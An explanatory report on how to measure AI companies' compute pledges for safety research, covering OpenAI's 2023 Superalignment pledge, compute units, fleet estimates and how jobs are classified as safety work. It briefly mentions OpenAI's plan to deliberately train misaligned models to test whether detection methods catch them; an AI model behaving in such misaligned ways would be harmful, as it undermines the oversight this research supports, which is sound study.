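# Measuring the compute devoted to AI safety research: shares, baselines, time windows and the gap between allocation and use

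## What a compute pledge states and the units it can use

A compute pledge is an AI company's public promise to devote a stated share of its computing power, or compute, to one kind of work, usually AI safety research. OpenAI made the best-known one on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, which announced a new research team and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, that is, getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend.

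That sentence gives a number, a date and a deadline, but it isn't enough to work out how many chips OpenAI should have been devoting to the problem on 1 January 2025. The first ambiguity is in its opening words.

A percentage pledge needs a baseline, the total to which the percentage applies. "Compute we've secured" might cover only the chips OpenAI had running that summer, or also chips it had ordered or contracted for but not yet received. It might include the chips serving ChatGPT's customers, or only those set aside for research. Read literally, "to date" fixes the baseline at July 2023, so it doesn't grow with the company. A few weeks later, Rob Wiblin of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours left out the date when he introduced an interview with Jan Leike, who led the new team with Ilya Sutskever. He described the pledge as "20% of their computational resources".

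The time window over which the compute is to arrive is also unclear. OpenAI made the pledge twice on the same page, and only one version mentions four years. In episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), Leike spoke of 20% of the compute secured so far and of solving the problem by mid-2027. This could mean a fixed quantity of compute for the researchers to use up over four years, or a fifth of the 2023 chips available to them throughout that period, which would be much more compute.

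OpenAI expected "many teams" to contribute, so the 20% was not simply the new team's budget and could include chips that other teams used for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI also described the effort as an addition to its existing work on the safety of current models. Chips used to keep ChatGPT from giving harmful answers therefore presumably could not count, although in practice that work can look much like work on aligning superintelligence.

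"Dedicating" compute can mean anything from including it in a plan to running programs on it. Fortune (2024) later reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never allocated the team the compute it had promised.

Answering any of these questions with a number requires a unit, and OpenAI didn't name one. A fifth of a company's compute could mean a fifth of its chips, its electricity, the arithmetic its chips perform, or its compute bill. These amounts differ, sometimes severalfold.

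### What AI chips do

Building and running a modern AI model mainly involves multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. Most of these calculations are independent of one another, and AI chips are processors designed to do huge numbers of them at once. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that this makes them much faster than ordinary processors at this work. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. A company's fleet is all the AI chips it can use at a given time, whether owned or rented. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

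Some of the fleet is used for training, the process that sets the numbers inside a model. The research organisation Epoch AI divides training roughly into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, and post-training, in which developers refine the model, for example by improving its reasoning or teaching it to refuse malicious requests. Training compute is the amount of compute used to train a single model.

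Experiments are runs that researchers make to test ideas and to find out how a method behaves as it is scaled up. Most contribute nothing directly to a finished product. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends leaving such discarded runs out of a model's training compute, on the grounds that they advance the field in general rather than that one model. This is sensible for deciding which models a law should cover, but it would be a poor rule for measuring safety research, because so much safety research consists of experiments. OpenAI's plan for its Superalignment work, for instance, included deliberately training misaligned models, which nobody would ever ship, to see whether its methods could detect them.

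Inference is running a finished model, whether a customer types a question or an employee uses the model for work inside the company. Safety work needs inference too. OpenAI, for example, planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, which is inference. Because safety work is spread across training, experiments and inference, measuring only one of them can't show its share of compute.

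### Why compute, and not money or staff

OpenAI's choice to pledge compute followed from its plan to build a roughly human-level automated researcher and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its efforts. If programs do most of the research, spending on researchers is mostly spending on compute, and a count of human staff would miss most of the workforce.

Compute is also scarce, and a company that gives it to one team withholds it from the others, so allocating it is a better signal of commitment than a hiring announcement. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A research budget in dollars would measure compute less directly, because it mixes chips with salaries and data, and the price of computing keeps changing. Using a percentage also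 lets a company publish the share without revealing its total compute.

The weakness of a compute pledge is that compute is only one input to research, and safety research may not need as much of it as other work does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented the company's division of compute as a view of the resources that power more capable models. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported the accompanying caution that safety research often does not need compute on the scale of frontier training, so its share of compute does not show the whole effort. A group that studies the inner workings of small models could do excellent work on very few chips. Heavy use of compute also does not guarantee results, since a group could retrain large models every week and learn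 little.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, there is no generally accepted standard for compute accounting, although many large companies have built elaborate internal tracking systems. Each company can therefore choose from about six units.

### Capacity and consumption

| Unit | What it counts | Capacity or consumption | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors in the fleet | Capacity | How fast each one is |
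| H100-equivalents | Peak speed, as a multiple of one Nvidia H100 | Capacity | How much of that speed the software reaches |
| Gigawatts | Electrical power the equipment can draw | Capacity | How much computing each watt buys |
| GPU-hours | Chips multiplied by hours | Consumption | How fast each chip is |
| FLOP | Single arithmetic operations | Consumption | The precision of the numbers |
| Dollars of cloud spending | Rent for a period | Consumption | Changes in price, discounts, extras |

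Capacity is a stock, which a company has at a given moment, and consumption is a flow, which adds up over a period. A hospital's 500 beds are a stock, for example, and the patient-nights it provides in a year are a flow. With compute, the two are often confused, partly because their units have such similar names. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one calculation on numbers with a fractional part, and total FLOP measures consumption. FLOP/s measures capacity, as the number of those operations a chip can do each second. A small cluster running for a year can use the same total FLOP as a large one running for a week. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements in pre-training methods and estimates, for each, both the total FLOP used to develop it and the FLOP/s of the hardware involved.

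The link between them is a multiplication, which Erben and colleagues write out for training runs:

*total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × time × utilisation*

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Language-model training usually reaches only 20% to 60% of the peak, because data moves through a chip's memory more slowly than the chip can calculate and some steps have to wait for others. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 peaks at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the training would take about 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days on that cluster. At 20%, the same number of operations would take about 53 million GPU-hours.

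Precision causes a different problem, because each halving of the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second, about twice its 16-bit figure. If a company gives safety researchers 20% of its GPU-hours, with all chips identical and equally utilised, and the researchers work in 16-bit while everyone else works in 8-bit, the researchers' share of the operations is 11%. Erben and colleagues note that models trained with equal numbers of operations are nearly equally good in 32-bit and in 16-bit, so whoever uses the slower format may really get less from each hour.

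A figure in gigawatts depends on which equipment it covers, though gigawatts seem the most solid of the units because power can be metered. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW, multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks, cooling and other overhead. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives over 10 GW for what must be largely the same hardware. Dividing 30 by 2.5 gives 12, so the smaller figure probably covers the chips alone.

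A dollar figure can also be either a total over a period or a rate at one moment. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year at that pace. The first figure is a total and the second is a rate, and because the company is growing so fast, its calendar-year total will match neither.

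### From gigawatts to chips

Companies seldom publish chip counts, so outsiders have to estimate the size of a fleet to know what 20% of it amounts to. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026), the most thorough public attempt, covers five developers and expresses their fleets in H100-equivalents. It converts each chip by dividing its specified 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, counts as 2.53, and Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66.

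The calculation for OpenAI starts from the company's disclosure that it had 1.9 GW of compute at the end of 2025.

1. OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true value may lie up to 50 MW to either side of 1,900 MW.
2. The figure could mean the power of the computing equipment (IT power) or that of the whole site with its cooling. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance. In the other case it divides by a factor between 1.1 and 1.7. It also allows for errors in OpenAI's own total, leaning slightly upward. The middle estimate after these corrections is 1,950 MW of IT power.
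3. Next comes the question of which chips draw this power. OpenAI rents mostly under long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for years, and Epoch AI assumes that what the company added each year resembles what Nvidia sold that year, shifted by a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
4. Each type of chip has a known appetite. A server with H100s needs 1,275 watts per chip, and one with GB200s 1,833. Epoch AI multiplies by about 1.14 for computing equipment outside the servers, which gives 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
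5. Dividing the power by the watts gives the number of chips of each type. Multiplying by each type's speed relative to the H100 and adding up gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

A rough check is possible by hand. In Epoch AI's model, OpenAI's fleet at that date had about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every Blackwell chip. Together, 1.48 of the former and one of the latter draw 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts and count as 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100-equivalents, or 945 per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,950 megawatts gives 1.84 million H100-equivalents. The full model's figure is a little lower, in part because it includes older, less efficient chips that this calculation leaves out.

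Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 being between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents. A fifth of the fleet would therefore have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 250,000 to 440,000. Much of the uncertainty at the lower end comes from the meaning of "1.9 GW". If OpenAI meant the power for whole sites, the fleet would be just over a million, which Epoch AI considers low enough to cast doubt on that reading.

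A second way to estimate how many H100-equivalents a company rents is to divide its annual rate of compute spending by the hourly price of one H100-equivalent and by the 8,760 hours in a year. Epoch AI has to rely on this method for Anthropic at the end of 2024 because no power figure exists for that date. It puts Anthropic's spending then at $3.58 billion a year and the price at $1.95 an hour, which gives 209,000 H100-equivalents.

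OpenAI's compute can be estimated from either spending or power. For the end of 2025, the two estimates are close, at 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, they are further apart, at 506,000 from spending (interval 297,000 to 773,000) and 384,000 from power (interval 276,000 to 485,000). The intervals overlap, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but a fifth of the larger exceeds a fifth of the smaller by 24,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B.

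The discrepancy probably comes from using annual spending to estimate the size of the fleet at year-end. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, but estimating its fleet on 31 December from those totals requires guessing how spending changed during the year. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly. That seems right, though the 2024 disclosure was only 0.6 GW, where rounding matters three times as much as it does at 1.9 GW.

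Comparisons between companies depend just as much on the unit. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of power at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo to investors, which is not a neutral source. That was 74% of OpenAI's power. Anthropic's total was 68% of OpenAI's in H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimates, and 42% in cloud spending for the year. Epoch AI's possible explanations for the lower spending figure include growth late in the year, cheaper chips from Amazon and Google, and differences in accounting. If two companies each promised 20% of their compute to safety, outsiders could not say with much confidence how the two amounts compared.

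A growing fleet also makes a share of capacity differ from a share of consumption, even with perfect data. If OpenAI's fleet grew smoothly from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents over 2025, its average size was about 900,000, and it offered about 7.9 billion H100-equivalent-hours over the year. At that volume, the $16.3 billion bill works out to about $2.07 an hour, which is plausible. A pledge of "20% of our 2025 compute" could fairly mean a fifth of those hours, equal to 180,000 H100-equivalents available all year, or a fifth of the fleet on 31 December, which is almost twice as much.

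Epoch AI describes its figures as compute that developers "use", but explains that this means compute available to them, some of which may occasionally sit idle. It does not estimate utilisation, so the figures do not show how much compute any company used in the stricter sense of what its jobs consumed, or for what purpose.

### A fifth of the chips and a fifth of the operations

Fleets contain chips of several ages, and their speeds differ greatly. Nvidia's A100 was its leading AI chip in 2021. *Compute Forecast* counts only chips with at least about a quarter of an H100's performance, a threshold it places just below the A100. A quarter of an H100 is therefore a round figure for the A100 that slightly understates its performance.

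A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips: 20,000 A100s, 40,000 H100s and 40,000 GB200s. These are equivalent to 5,000 + 40,000 + 101,200 = 146,200 H100s. If the company promises a fifth of its compute to safety research and hands over 20,000 chips, the amount of compute the researchers get depends on which types of chip they receive.

| The 20,000 chips | Share of chips | Share of power | Share of peak operations |
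|---|---|---|---|
| All A100s | 20% | 12% | 3.4% |
| All H100s | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| All GB200s | 20% | 26% | 35% |

Each row is a fifth of the chips, but the bottom row provides ten times as much compute as the top one. Rating the A100 at a third of an H100 would raise the top row only to 4.5%. Measuring the share by power instead of chip count distorts it less, because newer chips draw more electricity, but some distortion remains because they also do more operations per watt. The company would need about 11,600 of its GB200s to deliver a fifth of its operations. With A100s alone it would need 117,000, which is more than all the chips it has.

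The extreme rows are artificial, but developers do have an incentive to fill a chip pledge with older hardware. They most want newer chips for large training runs, and new generations arrive quickly. By January 2026, The Decoder reported, Nvidia's B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth. Cloud contracts typically last about five years, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites. A developer will therefore keep paying for chips well after its most demanding teams have stopped asking for them, and an obvious use for those chips is to give them to a research group that was promised a number of chips.

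Plenty of safety research uses small models, and an experiment that fits comfortably on an older chip such as an A100 only runs more slowly there. If a team has more ideas than people to test them, slower hardware might hardly hold it back. These are fair reasons to give a particular team older chips, but they don't fix the problem with the percentage, which outsiders will take as a share of what the company can do.

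Dollars can be a good measure of computing at a single moment, but they are a poor one across years. In August 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's survey of prices, an H100 rented for $1.30 an hour and a GB200 for $3.30. The ratio of those prices, 2.54, is almost exactly the ratio of the chips' speeds, so a fifth of the rental bill for those two chips then bought close to a fifth of their operations, whichever chip the company spent it on. In 2023, one-year rentals of an H100 cost about $3 an hour. Contracts of different lengths are not strictly comparable, but a dollar promised in 2023 clearly bought far more computing two years later.

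The cleaner remedy is to multiply each GPU-hour by the chip's rating in H100-equivalents, then divide the total for safety jobs by the total for the whole fleet. Precision and utilisation don't affect the result, because the rating depends only on the chip, and nobody can raise the share by handing over old hardware. Any company that knows which chips it rents can do this calculation. OpenAI attached no unit to its 20%, so the oldest fifth of its chips would have fitted the wording as well as the newest.

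## Share of what: one training run, all research, or the whole fleet

After weighting its GPU-hours by chip speed, a company still has to choose a total to divide them by. Three totals are in use, and for a large developer the largest can be more than a hundred times the smallest.

The smallest baseline is the training compute of one model, which covers its pre-training and post-training. It leaves out the experiments that led up to the training run, the models the company trained but shelved, and all use of the finished model. This is the figure outsiders are most likely to have, because lawmakers use it to decide which models to regulate.

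R&D compute is all the compute a company uses for research and development. It includes final training runs, experiments, failed runs, generating synthetic data (text one model generates to train another), and inference for the company's own researchers and coding agents. It excludes compute used to serve customers.

The whole fleet includes the chips used for R&D, for serving customers, and for running the models that check customers' traffic for misuse, as well as idle chips. Comparing a fleet with a training run requires multiplying its number of chips by time. A thousand chips supply a thousand chip-years in a year, whether or not they are used.

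### One disclosure, several percentages

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish how they divide their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. The proposal includes an example disclosure with hypothetical numbers, but Anthropic published a measurement of its own allocation in September 2026.

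In the example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities R&D, meaning any research that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Another 4% goes to R&D with minimal effect on capabilities. Serving customers takes 19%, customer traffic that the company later trains on takes 2%, and safeguard classifiers, the models that watch for misuse, take 4%. The remaining 7% is idle. (The 2% has to come on top of the 19%, since the figures otherwise add up to only 98%.)

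Safety research would mostly fall into the 4% of R&D that does little for capabilities, though people disagree about which jobs belong there. If we treat that 4% as the safety research, its share of each total is as follows.

| Total | Size of the total | Safety research as a share of it | What 20% of it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 100% of the fleet | 4.0% | 20% of the fleet |
| Running compute (fleet minus idle chips) | 93% | 4.3% | 18.6% |
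| R&D compute | 68% | 5.9% | 13.6% |

The company could truthfully publish any of the three percentages. The gap between them looks minor at this level, but it widens as the promised share grows. For a fleet of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the total is about 77,000 more than a fifth of R&D compute.

These shares can also change when the amount of compute used for safety research does not. Suppose the company rents enough extra chips to double the compute behind its customer traffic, which was 21% of the fleet. Safety research falls from 4% of the fleet to 3.3%, while its share of R&D stays at 5.9%. If the company instead cuts capabilities research from 64% of the fleet to 19% and sells the freed compute to customers, safety research stays at 4% of the fleet but rises to 17% of R&D.

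Larsen and Dean want companies to do something like this to slow AI development. In their example of a company that has done so, capabilities R&D has shrunk to 19% of compute and other R&D has grown to 11%. Other R&D has nearly tripled as a share of the fleet, but it has grown more than sixfold as a share of all R&D, from 5.9% to 37%. The R&D share is the better guide to what a company's researchers are working on, while the fleet share is the better guide to how much safety research is going on, provided the size of the fleet is known.

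The total has to include all the work that the company counts as safety. Safeguard classifiers are not R&D. If the company counted them as safety and divided by R&D compute, it would get 8 out of 68, or nearly 12%, but half of those 8 points would be work outside the total. Running compute does include the classifiers, and the same 8 points are 8.6% of it.

The boundary of R&D compute is also unclear. Larsen and Dean treat the 2% of customer traffic that feeds back into training as capabilities compute, since the company uses it both to answer customers and to train models. Adding it to R&D only lowers the safety share from 5.9% to 5.7%. Internal inference could matter much more. It includes evaluations, coding agents, and the practice attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of post-training. A company's accountants might group all this with customer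 inference. If 10 of the 64 points were internal inference and were counted that way, R&D would shrink to 58% of the fleet and the safety share would rise to 6.9%. As AI agents take over more of the research, how companies classify internal inference will matter more.

Larsen and Dean's definition of idle chips includes spares kept in case others fail, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. Leaving out the spares is reasonable because they have to stand by, but leaving out chips that a company could have put to work sooner is harder to justify. Idle chips can also make up much more than 7% of a company's total. Epoch AI estimates that only about 69% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were operating, because Google was buying chips so fast and they take months to install.

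### How small one training run is

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers normally keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said the total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

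To compare 10²⁶ operations with a fleet, one can convert them into chip-years, using an H100's peak speed for 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation as before:

*10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 8,000 chip-years*

Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents. The training run uses 0.7% of the computing a fleet of that size supplies in a year.

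A fifth of the training run is 1,600 chip-years. A fifth of the whole fleet for a year is 238,000 chip-years, about 150 times as much. If R&D took 68% of Anthropic's compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, a fifth of R&D would be 162,000 chip-years. Whether the share is of R&D or of the whole fleet therefore matters far less than whether it is of a single run.

None of the uncertainties in this calculation comes close to closing the gap. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fleet is 842,000 to 1.72 million, which puts the training run between 0.5% and 1% of a year's supply. Utilisation may well have been below 40%, particularly in reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating text. If it were 10% throughout, which is surely too pessimistic for pre-training, the run would take 32,000 chip-years, or 2.7% of a year's supply. Training in 8-bit numbers would lower the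 share.

Kaplan's statement is about most models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. The fleet figure, however, is a year old. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic gained roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents at an Amazon campus in Indiana, by Epoch AI's estimate, and in May it agreed to rent some 280,000 more from SpaceX. Adding just these two to the fleet figure would lower the run's share to about 0.5% of a year's supply.

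A training run's share of the fleet is larger when measured during the run than when averaged over a year. A run that used 8,000 chip-years in one month would occupy 96,000 H100s at once, or 8% of the end-2025 fleet.

A company can release several models a year, but even ten runs of this size would use less than 7% of the fleet's annual supply, so most of the compute must go to other uses.

### Where OpenAI's compute went

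Documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 give a rough idea of how it divided its compute spending. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI put its 2024 compute expenses at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it estimated the actual spending on research compute at $2 billion.

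Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between "training" and "research", so Epoch AI combined them as $5 billion of R&D. It then separately estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced the models OpenAI released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The largest was probably GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At middle values of 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, that run would have cost about $370 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million.

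Final training runs therefore took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, other R&D about two-thirds and inference a little over a quarter. A promise of one fifth could have meant any of these amounts:

| A fifth of | Amount in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.1 billion |
| What OpenAI booked as training | $0.6 billion |
| All R&D compute | $1.0 billion |
| All compute | $1.4 billion |

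The gap between the top two rows is the most likely to mislead, because people usually call both "training compute". OpenAI's training expenses were six times the cost of the runs that led to a release. The rest presumably paid for trial runs and models that were never released.

These figures are unaudited. The investor documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and R&D compute would be $6 billion if OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years instead of two. Epoch AI found the total plausible because, with $3.7 billion of revenue and large losses, OpenAI must have spent well over $4 billion that year.

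As at OpenAI, final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose that spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with their own estimates of what the two companies' released models had cost to train. Final runs came to 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, which could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share drops to about 12%. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size, with OpenAI spending $5 billion on R&D compute and MiniMax $141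 million.

Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of money, and that shares of operations would differ. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If OpenAI's final runs performed twice as many operations per dollar as the rest of its R&D, they would account for 9.6% of R&D spending but 17.5% of R&D operations.

R&D's share of compute also changes from year to year. In 2025 OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute, roughly half of its compute bill, down from nearly three-quarters in 2024. A promise of 20% of R&D compute would have been 15% of all OpenAI's compute in 2024 and 10% in 2025. In dollars it would still have grown, from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, because the total bill more than doubled.

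### What belongs in a training run

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the compute a developer uses to develop a finished system, including discarded branches of a run, data preparation, and calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. But Erben and colleagues would leave discarded runs out of a model's total.

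Casper and colleagues define the work that counts toward a legal threshold broadly, because they worry that developers will try to stay under the threshold by moving work outside the definition. A safety pledge gives developers a similar reason to prefer a narrow total, because a given amount of safety research then makes up a larger share of it.

Casper and colleagues worry most about the loophole created by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DeepSeek's V3 model became famous for a training budget of $6 million. They say V3 learned in part from R1, another DeepSeek model, and that the $6 million leaves out the cost of training R1. The industry's own guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, would allow that omission, while draft guidelines from the European Commission would count the teacher's training.

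An article by Epoch AI and policy researchers at Google DeepMind describes an older case that shows how much this can matter. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. Including BERT's training makes the total about 34 times larger, before adding the compute used to generate BERT's answers for DistilBERT to learn from. A fifth of DistilBERT's own training compute would be less than 1% of BERT's.

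Generating synthetic data usually adds less compute. For phi-4, a Microsoft model that relied on synthetic data unusually heavily, it took about 25% of the pre-training budget. This compute counts towards the total under the EU's AI Act. It did not count under President Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its estimates. The compute used by reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, also tends to go uncounted.

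These disputes all matter for deciding which models a law should cover, but they mostly disappear when the total is R&D compute. Failed runs, teacher models, synthetic data and reward models are all R&D, whether or not they count toward a particular model. The main exception is work done on another company's chips. For example, phi-4's synthetic data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of the compute behind phi-4 was never part of Microsoft's R&D total. Casper and colleagues would let developers estimate the compute behind such purchases from their market price.

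One of their recommendations would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for dangers to national security, as long as they can justify each exemption to an auditor. This is sensible for a legal threshold, because a company shouldn't face heavier regulation for testing its model more thoroughly. But applied to a safety share, the rule would remove from the total the work that the share is meant to measure. In Larsen and Dean's example, the 4% for safety research would then be divided by the 64% for capabilities research, giving 6.3%. That is a ratio of safety to capabilities research, not a share of the total, and it would exceed 100% for a company that did more safety research than capabilities research.

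### Whose chips are in the fleet

Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. When a business uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud, the model runs on Microsoft's chips, which OpenAI can't reassign to its researchers. Whether such chips count as "OpenAI's compute" depends on the definition. Epoch AI estimates that the choice changes either developer's total by around 10% to 25%.

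Anthropic and OpenAI account for partner-hosted models differently. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud partners use to run Claude and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the chips Microsoft used to run the OpenAI models it sold, and booked only a fifth of the revenue from those sales. Epoch AI follows each company's practice, so its estimate for Anthropic includes partner-hosted models and its estimate for OpenAI probably doesn't.

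For Anthropic, the partner-hosted share of compute has to be inferred from revenue. Its cloud partners reportedly received $360 million in 2025 as their share of sales. If that was 20% to 40% of what customers paid, the sales were about $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models. Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, so Epoch AI concludes that partner-hosted models used only about 10% of the company's compute. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that including Microsoft's chips would add about 25%, and at most 50%.

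If including partner-hosted models adds 25% to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, the fleet grows from 1.74 million to about 2.18 million H100-equivalents, and a fifth of it grows from 348,000 to 435,000. Excluding partner-hosted models from Anthropic's fleet reduces a fifth of it from 238,000 to 214,000. Anthropic's total is 68% of OpenAI's if only Anthropic's includes partner-hosted models, 62% if neither does, and 55% if both do.

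For a safety pledge, it makes more sense to leave out chips that the developer doesn't control. A pledge to devote compute to research is a promise about how to divide that compute, and OpenAI has no say in how Microsoft divides its own chips. OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models since April 2026, which is a further reason not to count those chips as OpenAI's. Anthropic's case is less clear because it pays for the compute.

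Labs inside larger companies have a similar but bigger problem. Epoch AI estimates that Google was running about 3.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, shares them with advertising, search and Google's cloud customers. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's research and models account for 35% of that half and 57% of the other half, which makes 46% overall, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. A fifth of Google's compute would be about 680,000 H100-equivalents, while a fifth of DeepMind's would be about 320,000. The DeepMind figure could easily be anywhere from 200,000 to 510,000, because the percentages behind it are largely guesswork.

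Meta has the same difficulty, because the models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram use perhaps half of its chips. If either company pledged "20% of our compute", it would need to specify which part of the business the pledge covered.

Companies also rent chips to each other. SpaceX's own AI lab used the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent the entire site. Epoch AI counts chips by who uses them, so Colossus 1 now belongs in Anthropic's total. If SpaceX calculated its safety share from the chips it owns, its total would also include Colossus 1.

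## Which computing jobs count as safety research

Once a company has settled on a total, it must still decide which of its jobs count as safety research. The compute used by those jobs is the numerator of the safety share. In Larsen and Dean's example it came to 4% of the fleet, but sorting the same jobs differently could have halved or tripled that figure. Anthropic had to choose its own rule when it measured its compute in September 2026.

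A company can sort jobs by team, counting everything its safety staff run as safety research. It can also sort them by purpose, or by effect, leaving out any job that also makes models more capable.

### Team, purpose and effect

The easiest way to sort jobs is by team, because computing clusters normally record whose account started each job and nobody has to judge what the job was about. But team membership is a poor guide to the type of research, since safety staff help with product launches and people outside the safety team do safety work. OpenAI expected many teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence, which left room for a dispute over whether it had promised compute to one team or to work on the problem across the company. The largest training runs belong to no single team. AI agents also now start some jobs, so an account name may not identify a team.

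Sorting jobs by purpose comes closest to what people mean by safety research, and it includes safety work done anywhere in the company. But somebody has to state the purpose, usually the researcher who wants the chips, and a job can have more than one. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the resulting dispute, in which some people accuse AI labs of doing capabilities work and calling it alignment, while others think the two are so entangled that nobody can do good alignment research without making models more capable. TW123 suspects that the question is often whether a given researcher is a good person for doing the work. A count of compute doesn't have to settle that, because a researcher can be sincere about a job that mostly improves the company's product.

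Sorting jobs by their effect avoids having to judge whether their stated purpose is sincere, but effects often appear late. An experiment in March may look useless for capabilities until somebody finds a use for it in June, after the company has published its March figures. A job can also fail to improve any model and have nothing to do with safety, such as a survey of how office workers use a chatbot or an unsuccessful attempt to speed up pre-training.

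All three methods give the same answer for a small deception experiment that the safety team runs and nobody else uses. They differ on mixed-purpose work, which serves both safety and more capable models. At a large AI company, this work can be most of the compute that could count as safety research.

### Definitions written for slowing AI down

The most careful attempts at a definition come from people who want to measure capabilities work rather than safety research. They hope to slow, or "pace", AI development by limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities work, so they need to define it.

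In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition under which a large cut in capabilities compute would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rename or rearrange their work to escape the label. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a job, even where they disagree about how much it really helps.

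As they point out, a definition that called everything an AI company does a capabilities activity would pass all these tests. Theirs is narrower, because it leaves certain kinds of work outside the capabilities total:

- External access is the use of models by people outside the company. Westover and Sheffield value it because it spreads power, and because it spreads information about what the models can do.
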